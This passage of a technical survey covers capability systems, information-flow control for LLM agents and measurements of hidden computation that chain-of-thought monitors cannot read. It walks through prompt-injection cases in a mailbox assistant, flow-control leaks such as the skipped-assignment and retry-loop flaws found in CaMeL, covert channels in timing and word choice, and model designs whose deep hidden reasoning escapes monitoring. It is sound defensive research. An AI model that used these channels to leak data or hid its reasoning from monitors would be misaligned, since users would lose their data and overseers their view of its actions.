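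These proofs do not cover the libraries or the Scala compiler, which could contain errors. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count the compiler, the capability library and the software that runs the program among the components users have to trust. They also write that a further semantic proof would be needed to establish that safe mode delivers what it promises.

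Pham and colleagues found a mistake in the type of Scala's `Try`, which runs a piece of code, catches any exception and stores the outcome. The type presented the stored outcome as pure because `Try` does not keep the code it ran. But a program that later retrieves the outcome can raise the stored exception again, which uses a capability that the type omitted. A proof about the core language could not have revealed the mistake, because it assumes that library types are correct. The corrected type retains the capabilities for raising exceptions and drops the others, such as access to files.

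### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which is what a program can access directly, from *authority*, which includes the effects it can cause through others. Suppose one program may read a password file and another may not. If the first sends copies to the second, the second has authority to read the file, though it lacks permission.

A program may have permission to write only to the manager, but its authority extends to whatever the manager does after reading the message. If the manager has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and can write to anyone, an instruction planted in a summary the program sends might make the assistant forward confidential messages, without any program breaking a capability rule.

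Tracing references gives an upper limit on a program's authority within the system. The program can't reach a resource if no path of references leads to it, but if a path exists, whether the program can reach the resource depends on how the objects along the path behave. The path from `sender` leads to the general mailer, so a reviewer who looked only at references would conclude that the program might write to anyone. To rule this out, the reviewer has to read the code of `sender`, which is short, but doesn't have to understand the program that uses it.

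This analysis avoids a difficulty like the one in Rice's theorem. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that for some systems of access rules, no algorithm can always determine whether a program could gain a particular right. Miller and Shapiro point out that the result depends on the rules, and researchers have shown that the question is decidable for at least three protection systems.

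### The claim that capabilities cannot confine

A program is *confined* if it cannot pass information or access to anyone outside a chosen group. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that a system relying only on capabilities could not enforce a related rule that programs cleared for secret data must not write to less secret places. Others cited his argument for decades as a reason to avoid capabilities.

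In Boebert's example, a low-clearance program can read and write a low-level memory segment. A high-clearance program can read both that segment and a secret one, but must not write to the low one. The attack has three steps:

1. The low program stores its own capability for writing to the low segment in that segment.
2. The high program reads the segment and obtains the capability.
3. The high program uses it to copy secrets into the low segment, where the low program can read them.

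Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works in the system Boebert described. But it assumes that a program can send a capability wherever it can send data, which is false in most capability systems. In E and in operating systems such as KeyKOS, the software distinguishes the two. A designer can therefore let the high program read data but not capabilities from the low segment, so the attack fails at the second step. Miller and Shapiro also answer Boebert's example with a few lines of E that define an object through which one program can pass whole numbers to another in one direction only.

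A program must also be confined from the moment it starts. In Miller and Shapiro's construction, a customer receives only the code of an untrusted calculator, starts it without any outside references, and then decides which ones to give it. A service already running may have connections the customer cannot see. Their argument leaves out covert channels, such as timing.

Boebert's objection does hold where a capability is just a string of characters, and language models handle many such strings. A password-reset link in an email lets anyone who has it take over an account, and a shared-document link may open the document for whoever receives it. These links are ordinary text, so a model can copy them into any message it can send. Scala's capabilities are safer in this respect because they exist only inside the running program. The model can write the name `sender` in an email, but the name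 doesn't give the recipient the capability.

### Complete control and good grants

These guarantees depend on a program being able to affect the outside world only through its capabilities, a property Odersky and colleagues call capability completeness. A tool that runs shell commands can violate this property, just as it can bypass a restricted language, because the compiler checks only whether a program may start a command. They recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox, which restricts a process from outside.

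Someone also has to choose which capabilities to hand out. In Hardy's case, programmers could decide in the compiler's code which capability served which purpose. A language model makes such choices based on all the text it has read, including text an attacker planted. If the assistant holds a sender for every contact, an attacker can still make it write to the wrong contact. The application should therefore create only the senders the request needs, before the model reads any mail. This is easy when the user names the manager. It is harder for the holiday notice, because someone has to decide who counts as a regular collaborator. A reply to an incoming email goes to whoever wrote it, who may be the attacker.

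Even well-chosen capabilities can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a program has legitimate access to both `files` and `sender`, and splits the rejected call into two steps:

```
val text = files.read("salaries")
run(() => sender.send("Salaries", text))
```

The compiler accepts this version because the salaries are already ordinary text when the function runs, and text has no capture set. The type is still correct, since the function uses only `sender`, but the function sends the salaries. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues that runs agents' Scala programs, can prevent this by wrapping the contents of files marked as secret. A program can process the contents only with pure functions, and the result stays wrapped, so the program cannot pass the text to `sender`. This protects the salaries only if someone has already marked the file as secret.

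## What information-flow types guarantee

Capture checking tracks which capabilities a program uses, while information-flow control tracks data. Each piece of data carries a label, anything computed from it inherits the label, and software checks the label before the data leaves the system. This can prevent leaks that a permission check would miss. How much it prevents depends on which property the designer has proved, and language models make the labels much harder to use.

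### The lattice of labels

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) defines a policy as a finite set of labels and a relation ≤, where A ≤ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. In the simplest policy, public ≤ secret, so a program may copy public text into a secret file but may not copy secret text into a public one. The relation must be transitive, because a program that may copy a to b and then b to c can in effect copy a to c.

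When a program combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as both of their labels. The *join* of labels A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label to which both may flow. For example, the join of public and secret is secret.

Costa and colleagues also use richer labels that list who may read the data. Suppose the mailbox belongs to Ann. Ann, Ben and Cat may read one email thread, while Ann, Cat and Dan may read another. A summary of both threads may go only to people who may read both:

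{Ann, Ben, Cat} ⊔ {Ann, Cat, Dan} = {Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ann, Cat, Dan} = {Ann, Cat}

A smaller set of readers is therefore a higher label. Integrity labels list who may have influenced the data. The join of two integrity labels is their union, because anyone who influenced either thread may have influenced the summary. If the only integrity labels are trusted and untrusted, with trusted ≤ untrusted, then anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A system can track both kinds at once by giving each piece of data a pair of labels.

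A lattice cannot stop someone from combining two facts that they may receive separately. This follows from the definition of the join, since any place that may receive both A and B may also receive A ⊔ B.

### Noninterference

Labels keep track of information, but someone must still state what they should achieve. Goguen and Meseguer proposed *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

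Their model is a machine that receives a sequence w of commands, each from a particular user. Let out_u(w) be what user u sees after the sequence, and let p_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with u if, for every w,

out_u(w) = out_u(p_G(w))

Suppose the personnel department and Ben use the same computer. If the department does not interfere with Ben, his screen looks the same whether the department has entered a thousand salaries or never logged in. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference covers indirect routes as well as copying, provided they end in an output that the model includes. It does not cover what users can infer from information they are allowed to have. If Ben may see the team's total pay and every salary except one, he can find the last by subtraction.

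Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* defines noninterference for a single program by comparing two runs. For any two starting memories that agree on all public variables, the final memories must also agree on those variables if both runs finish successfully. Someone who sees only the public results then learns nothing about the secrets.

### A leak without copying

In this program, `salary` is secret and `answer` is public:

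```
answer = "no"
if salary > 100000:
    answer = "yes"
send(answer)
```

The recipient learns whether the salary exceeds 100,000, even though no line copies it. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, as opposed to an *explicit flow* such as `answer = salary`. Information flows even when the program skips the third line, because the recipient can infer from "no" that the test failed.

Volpano, Smith and Irvine, in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), turned Denning's checks into typing rules. The rules for assignment and branching are:

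```
x : τ var     e : τ
───────────────────
  x := e : τ cmd

e : τ     c₁ : τ cmd     c₂ : τ cmd
───────────────────────────────────
   if e then c₁ else c₂ : τ cmd
```

In each rule, the conditions are above the line and the conclusion is below it. The symbol τ is a label, and `x : τ var` means that the variable x has that label. An expression e has type τ if it reads only variables labelled τ or lower. A command c has type τ cmd if it assigns only to variables labelled τ or higher.

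Two further rules make the system flexible. The checker may treat a public expression as secret, so a program can store a public number in a secret variable. It may also treat a secret command, which assigns only to secret variables, as a public command, which may assign to any variable that is public or higher.

In the salary program, the condition reads `salary`, so its type is secret and the checker cannot lower it. The branching rule then allows commands under that condition to assign only to secret variables. The third line assigns to `answer`, which is public, so the checker rejects the program. Making `answer` secret would only move the error to the last line, because `send` accepts only public text.

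Volpano and colleagues prove that every program that passes these rules satisfies noninterference. The proof for a branch has two cases. If the condition is public, it has the same value in both runs, so they take the same branch. If it is secret, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can change a public variable. In both cases the public variables still agree afterwards.

The rules also reject some harmless programs, such as one that sets `answer` to "no" in both branches. Noninterference is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no checker can be exact for all programs.

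### Checking before a run and tracking during it

Volpano and colleagues' checker needs to know every variable's label before the program starts. The mailbox assistant cannot supply all of these, because it does not know what its search will find. Software can instead attach labels to data during the run, but Denning shows that an obvious way of doing so fails. The example is a program by J. S. Fenton, given here with new names:

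```
a = false; b = false
if not secret: a = true
if not a: b = true
send(b)
```

Suppose the software changes a variable's label to secret whenever the program assigns to it under a secret condition. If `secret` is false, `a` becomes true and its label becomes secret. The next test fails, so `b` remains false and public. If `secret` is true, the program skips the assignment to `a`, which stays false and public. The next test passes, so the program sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because the condition looks public. Either way, `b` equals `secret` and is labeled public, so the program may send it.

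The software misses the leak because it labels a variable only when an assignment runs, and this assignment never does. In Denning's remedy, a compiler finds every variable that a branch could change and adds an instruction that raises the labels of those variables even if the program skips the branch.

The flaw still occurs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found it in CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it with labels. In their example, an attacker wants an email whenever a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends the email directly inside the test, but allows one that passes the test's result through a skipped assignment.

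A run-time check can also leak information when it blocks an operation. Denning describes a program that conveys a secret number x by deliberately causing x violations, which its owner counts in the record of aborted operations. Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in CaMeL. A retry loop outside the labelled part of the system could detect whether the policy had blocked an attempt. This revealed one bit, and the loop could repeat the process until it had revealed the whole secret. Checking a program before it runs avoids this leak because a rejected program never starts. But such a check examines only the program's text, so it misses flows caused by a compiler bug or a hardware fault.

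*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. The model writes the complete plan in a restricted language. The software then follows labels through the plan's data and branches, and ends the request if the plan breaks the policy. The model does not get a second attempt, so it cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

### Explicit secrecy

Many practical tools track only explicit flows, a technique called taint tracking. In *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues attribute the technique's success to the fact that it ignores flows through a program's branches, which are hard to track in most real languages. They then examine what such tools guarantee.

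Their starting point is a definition by Dennis Volpano called weak secrecy. Take any run of the program and write down only the assignments and outputs that it executed, without the tests. The resulting list, treated as a program of its own, must satisfy noninterference. For a high salary, the four-line program gives:

```
answer = "no"
answer = "yes"
send(answer)
```

This list sends "yes" whatever the salary is, and the list for a low salary always sends "no". The original program therefore satisfies weak secrecy, although it leaks. Explicit secrecy extends the definition to other languages, including self-modifying machine code, by considering how each step changes memory instead of how the instruction is written.

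Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference in that it allows implicit flows, but noninterference does not imply explicit secrecy. For example, a program might send `salary` if the salary is zero and the number 0 otherwise. It always sends 0, so it satisfies noninterference, but it fails explicit secrecy because one of its runs executes `send(salary)`.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for an agent loop that tracks labels. They consider noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could call almost no tools with publicly visible effects. With explicit secrecy, however, an outsider who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer something from the agent's choices.

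Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in a small language for agents, including programs that run model-written code. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs. Because a model's outputs are random, this property compares probabilities. Smith gives an example by John McLean that shows why comparing only the possible outcomes is not enough. One part of a program sets a public variable to a secret between 1 and 100, another sets it to a random number in the same range, and a coin flip decides which runs last. The variable can end up as any number in the range whatever the secret is, but it equals the secret with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200.

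| How the secret gets out | Basic noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The program copies it into a message | Excluded | Excluded |
| A branch decides which message to send | Excluded | Missed |
| The program never finishes for some secrets | Missed | Missed |
| The running time depends on the secret | Missed | Missed |

Running time can vary even when the amount of work does not. Smith describes a program with two branches that appear equally long. On one server, the program took twice as long when the secret was 0, because it then alternated between two lists that did not both fit in the processor's cache.

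### The mailbox after one untrusted message

The text of an ordinary program shows what each result depends on. If an instruction adds a to b, the sum needs the join of their labels, and the label of an unrelated variable doesn't matter. A language model computes each token from everything in its context, and no one can reliably say which parts shaped the output. The safe rule is therefore to give every output the join of all the labels in the context.

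Suppose the policy allows the assistant to send mail only when the request to send comes from a trusted context:

1. Ann asks for a summary of the Project X emails to go to the manager. The context is trusted.
2. The search returns nine emails from colleagues, which the software labels trusted, and one from a stranger, which it labels untrusted.
3. All ten enter the conversation. The join of nine trusted labels and one untrusted label is untrusted.
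4. The model requests the send function. The request is untrusted, so the software refuses it, even if the stranger only asked about parking.
5. The stranger's email stays in the conversation, so every later request is untrusted too. The assistant cannot send anything to anyone in this conversation.

The method gives a firm guarantee because the refusal in step 4 does not depend on the model recognising an attack. The refusal also blocks the summary Ann asked for.

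Confidentiality labels become more restrictive in the same way. After reading the two threads above, the assistant may share what it writes only with Ann and Cat. If it then reads a message that only Ann and Dan may see, it may share what it writes next only with Ann.

A designer can choose a looser policy, such as the one in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which lets an agent send data if the context is trusted or if all the recipients are allowed to read it. Under this policy, a planted instruction could still make the assistant send Cat a misleading summary, but could not make it send a confidential thread to an outsider.

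The gradual loss of permissions is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a simulator while varying the number and kinds of agents and the connections between them. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but none could prevent the loss entirely.

One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the model's context. The FIDES planner stores such text in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading it. Another remedy is to identify which inputs influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and others that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it needs only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced an output, and a language model then decides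 whether to allow the action. Because that decision is a learned judgement, the system as a whole gives no firm guarantee.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict labels block much legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, Girrens and Wang's system completed 53% of tasks without flow control and 29% with it, mainly because legitimate plans often pass untrusted data, such as search results, to a sensitive action.

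Practical systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. *Declassification* permits a specified release of sensitive information, such as when Ann lets the assistant send one confidential figure to an outside accountant. *Endorsement* lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, such as when Ann checks the stranger's email and lets the assistant act on it.

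Allowing exceptions to the typing rules weakens the proofs. Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails if programmers can simply convert untrusted values into trusted ones, and that it is then hard to say what the type system still guarantees. Garby and colleagues recover part of the guarantee by separating a label's confidentiality from its integrity. They prove that endorsing data, which changes only its integrity, leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

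The scope of an exception also matters. Kolluri and colleagues consider an untrusted email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a sensitive tool call. The user could approve each call separately or endorse the whole email once. Endorsing the email saves work, but it also covers any planted instruction the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket option for declassification, because whether it is appropriate to release private information depends heavily on the situation.

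*Agent libOS* (2026) limits each permission to release data to one use, for exact content from one sender to one destination. This prevents an agent from reusing the permission for another message, but it cannot control what the recipient does with the data.

### Limiting a channel's capacity

An exception can also limit how much information gets through. Costa and colleagues let an isolated model read an untrusted email and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The format becomes part of the answer's label, so the policy may allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

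An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit and a choice among eight options up to three. A thousand yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so they carry up to a thousand bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. They carry less if the answers are related, so asking the same question a thousand times still reveals only one bit.

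An attacker can learn a secret with a few well-chosen questions. If a salary is a whole number below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), an attacker can find it exactly in 20 questions by asking each time whether it lies in the upper half of the remaining range. Software that limits how much it reveals about a secret must therefore count every answer about it, including answers from earlier attempts and other conversations.

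The same arithmetic limits how much the agent's choices can reveal under explicit secrecy. An outsider who sees which of eight tools the agent calls learns at most three bits per call, or 60 bits from 20 calls.

The number of bits does not measure the possible damage. An attacker who controls the one-bit answer to "Is this invoice genuine?" may be able to trigger a payment. Garby and colleagues add that on any particular run, nobody can tell from an admitted value whether it was the intended exception or a leak.

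### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. Lampson grouped the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** use anything the program can change and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services.
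- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the disk, and another program can detect the changes in its own speed.

Some storage channels are easy to overlook. On a system that prevents a file from being open for reading and writing at once, a program can signal a bit by opening or not opening a file it only has permission to read. An outsider can learn the bit by trying to write to the file, which fails if the file is open.

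In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning proposed compile-time checking as an answer to the confinement problem. The check can prove that a supposedly nonconfidential result, such as a bill, does not depend on confidential data. But Denning's model excludes covert channels. Noninterference proofs assume that an observer sees only the outputs in the model, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model. A covert channel, such as the processor caches that Spectre exploited, violates this assumption but does not make the theorem false.

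Lampson estimated that a restricted format could reduce the information leaked through a bill to "a few bits or tens of bits". To reduce it to zero, the customer would have to determine the bill, for example by calculating it from published prices. Similarly, to block covert channels, the operating system would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk requests until the program's visible behaviour matched what the customer specified. Because this can waste computing resources, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a leak of limited capacity.

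In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels has little effect on a system's performance, but closing covert channels seems to slow it unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users can still tell the time outside the system.

Suppose the mailbox assistant sends one email at some point in an hour, and the recipient notes the second at which it arrives. The timing can carry log₂ 3600, or almost 12 bits. If the mail server releases messages only every 15 minutes, there are four possible arrival times, so the timing can carry two bits. If the server releases messages only once an hour, at a fixed time, the timing carries nothing, but whether an email arrives can still carry one bit unless the assistant sends one every hour.

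The wording of the email is a much larger channel. If a summary has 100 places where either of two words would do, the choices can carry 100 bits to a reader who knows the code. A fixed template would remove these choices, but then the assistant could no longer write a summary.

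## Measurements of hidden computation in trained models

Labels and permissions restrict what an agent can send or reach. Another safeguard is to have a reader, often a second language model, check what the agent's model writes before it acts, since a plan to leak a file may show up in its chain of thought. This works only to the extent that the model has to write its reasoning down. Theorems about transformers suggest that a network of fixed depth must do so once a problem is long enough, but they don't give the threshold for any particular model. In 2026, researchers began to calculate these thresholds and compare them with what models solve without writing anything.

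### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of computation steps that passes through no human-readable intermediate. They count elementary operations rather than layers, because an operation that only rescales numbers might or might not count as a layer, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a plain one. Each step either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. As in a Boolean circuit, any number of operations can run in parallel, so adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

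Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). This makes two steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the four products (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). This makes four.
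3. The output neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps). This makes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, and it grows slowly with width. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, the network would have over a million weights, but its depth would be only 25, because each of the two sums would take ten steps instead of two.

For a language model, the algorithm starts at each readable output and works back through the operations that produced it, stopping wherever it reaches something else a person can read. It adds up the steps along the longest path. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the search never goes back further than one pass through the layers.

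The result is an upper bound. Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and is not vastly larger than the network. (Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace a long computation.) Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but the network's depth cannot exceed that of any circuit that meets both conditions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights, and wrote a program that automates it. T is the number of tokens, and the last two columns are for the longest text each model accepts.

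| Model | Formula | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the depth of the largest model. The program's figures are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards. But the program takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

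The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many weights per token, had a much greater depth of 11,268. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But when Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on Gemma 4 in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, they got a greater depth for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights (21,235) than for a conventional one with 31 billion (13,750). Neither comparison establishes which kind of model is deeper, because these depths are upper bounds and one may be much looser than another.

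### How depth grows in other designs

The same method shows how the bound grows as a design gets larger. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width (how many numbers represent each token) and K the number of reasoning steps. Leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find:

| Design | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
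| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

When a text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, log₂ T only doubles, from about 10 to about 20. In a recurrent network, a chain of steps can also run from each token to the next through the internal state, so the longest possible chain grows a thousandfold.

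In latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a token at the end of each pass. Meta's experimental COCONUT works this way. If nobody can read the states in between, a thousand such steps make the hidden computation a thousand times as deep as in a single pass.

Memory removes the limit if it stores internal values rather than plain-text notes. If the mailbox assistant saved these values after each request and loaded them for the next, it could continue an unreadable computation for months, and the computation's depth would depend on how often people had used the assistant.

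### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which intermediates count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether someone who sees the intermediate can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at what training optimised the intermediate for. For example, a model that learned to predict human writing will probably use words much as people do, at least until other training changes how it uses them.

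Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a test. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output. A model that reasons in invented tokens with no assigned meaning fails this condition, and so does one that passes on its internal state.
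- Nobody has changed the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. For example, a model might sample several tokens and feed back the sum of their internal representations, but a sum of words has no counterpart in ordinary text.

They also conclude from these conditions that written tokens could take on meanings no person would recognise if training traced errors back through them. Training usually does this through a network's internal values, adjusting the network so that earlier values become more useful to later layers.

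The longest chain of steps that passes through no such output is called the *NLS depth* because natural language separates one stretch of hidden computation from the next. A company can work it out before training from the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the model. To make this possible, Sheffield and colleagues ignore what ordinary later training does to the text, so NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish. They considered requiring the text to remain legible, but thought that companies might then train models to write clean-looking reasoning that was less honest.

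### A worked formula

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, in which L is the number of layers, d the width and S the number of tokens, with each logarithm rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Most of this comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each layer has four sums in which the number of terms is the width or a small multiple of it, and one sum over all the tokens in the text. The 17 covers a shorter sum inside the attention stage and various small operations.

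Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷):

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the length of the text adds 60 steps, and doubling the width adds 240. Running the whole stack of layers twice for each token, as a looped transformer does, doubles the total from 5,160 steps to 10,320.

Without looping, this model can carry out about five million sequential steps while writing a thousand tokens of reasoning, but at most 5,160 without producing a token. A latent-reasoning model of the same size could do all five million without producing any tokens. Depth is therefore much more useful for distinguishing these two designs than for comparing two ordinary transformers.

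These figures are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, however complicated it is, which lets them merge operations. Their detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps, compared with 4,490 in the earlier hand calculation. (The formula gives 1,976 for the same model, so it is a good approximation in this case.)

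By their count, no chain-of-thought model with public weights has an NLS depth above 17,000. They do not know the figures for closed models but would be surprised by anything over twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, depth grows as the eighth root. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and 5^(1/8) is about 1.22, so depth would double every three to four years, although running the layers twice would double it in a single release.

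Two models stand out in Sheffield and colleagues' data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalising procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, with 100 steps per run, for a total of 12,200 steps. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contribute to a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, a less clear case, uses a recurrent component that normally runs token by token. An equivalent parallel calculation is much shallower, so the model's depth is only moderately higher than a normal transformer's. They find the increase somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

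### Tests without written reasoning

A model's depth limits what it can compute between one token and the next. To find out what it computes in practice, researchers ask it to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The best tests require a single number or word, so that the model cannot reason within the answer.

Researchers often report the results as a *time horizon*. A model has a three-minute horizon if it solves half of the problems that take a skilled person three minutes, and fewer of the longer ones. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and others, estimates such horizons for leading models without a chain of thought. Engels and colleagues cite it as evidence that hidden reasoning increases as models get larger, even when the architecture stays the same. They also cite findings that recent models can link several facts in one pass and do better at mathematics when meaningless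 filler tokens follow the question. The filler result is consistent with the proofs about padding, which show that extra tokens allow more parallel computation but add no depth.

A success in such a test shows that the model can do at least that much hidden computation, but a failure is harder to interpret. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability. Researchers could train it on similar problems first, but the training might teach it a new ability. A horizon also becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly all the problems, because the length at which it starts to fail is then beyond the range tested. Researchers can run the test only once the model exists, whereas a company can calculate depth from the design before building it.

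### DiffusionGemma

A study of Google's DiffusionGemma shows that measurements of hidden computation depend heavily on what counts as readable. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. After each round, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens the model predicts are likely there.

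Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways. If nobody can read the lists, a hidden chain can run through all 48 rounds, and the upper bound is 608,016. This is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted DiffusionGemma. If the lists are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. (In normal use the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher number is usually about three times too large.)

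They then tested whether the lists are readable. They kept only the tokens in each list that the model gave a probability above 3%, and its scores in coding, mathematics and science stayed the same. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, the final token at the same position or a nearby one. So the lists consist mostly of guesses at the final text. This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not need unreadable information to perform well. But the unmodified model still passes on the full lists, so the lower bound strictly holds only for the restricted version, and only if the remaining tokens are readable.

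DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on standard tests of whether a monitor can work out what a model did from what it wrote. One reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes long answers block by block, so its reasoning still passes through finished text between blocks. Within a block, however, the final text can leave out something the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

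Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because nothing in its training tied the lists to anything people can understand. They welcome attempts to decode such states but expect decoding to work less well as models grow. The two groups agree about how the network is built but judge readability differently, so the depths they assign differ by a factor of about 26. A rule based on training is easier to apply in advance, but experiments give better evidence about a particular model. Developers would have to repeat them for each new model, since heavy reinforcement learning could make its internal states harder to read.

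### The GPT-6 Astra case

Hidden depth became a subject of public dispute in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design potentially reckless. He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

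Looping is attractive because it saves money. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But he mistakenly writes that a looped model produces only a final answer, with no chain of thought in natural language. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself remove the visible reasoning. A looped model may need to write less, but so may a larger model. Looped and ordinary layers also count the same in the formula for NLS depth, so 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 layers run once.

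Looping still warrants separate treatment for two reasons. In some designs the number of loops can vary, so a developer could make a finished model deeper without adding layers. In one proposed variant, loops share the stored values that attention reads. Hidden state can then pass from the last loop of one token to the first loop of the next, so depth grows in proportion to text length.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he was counting depth in roughly the way Sheffield and colleagues do, this rules out the most worrying designs, because latent reasoning from token to token would multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. But Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could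 be two or three times as deep as they were. Outsiders cannot calculate the number of steps from this ratio, because GPT-4's depth is not public.

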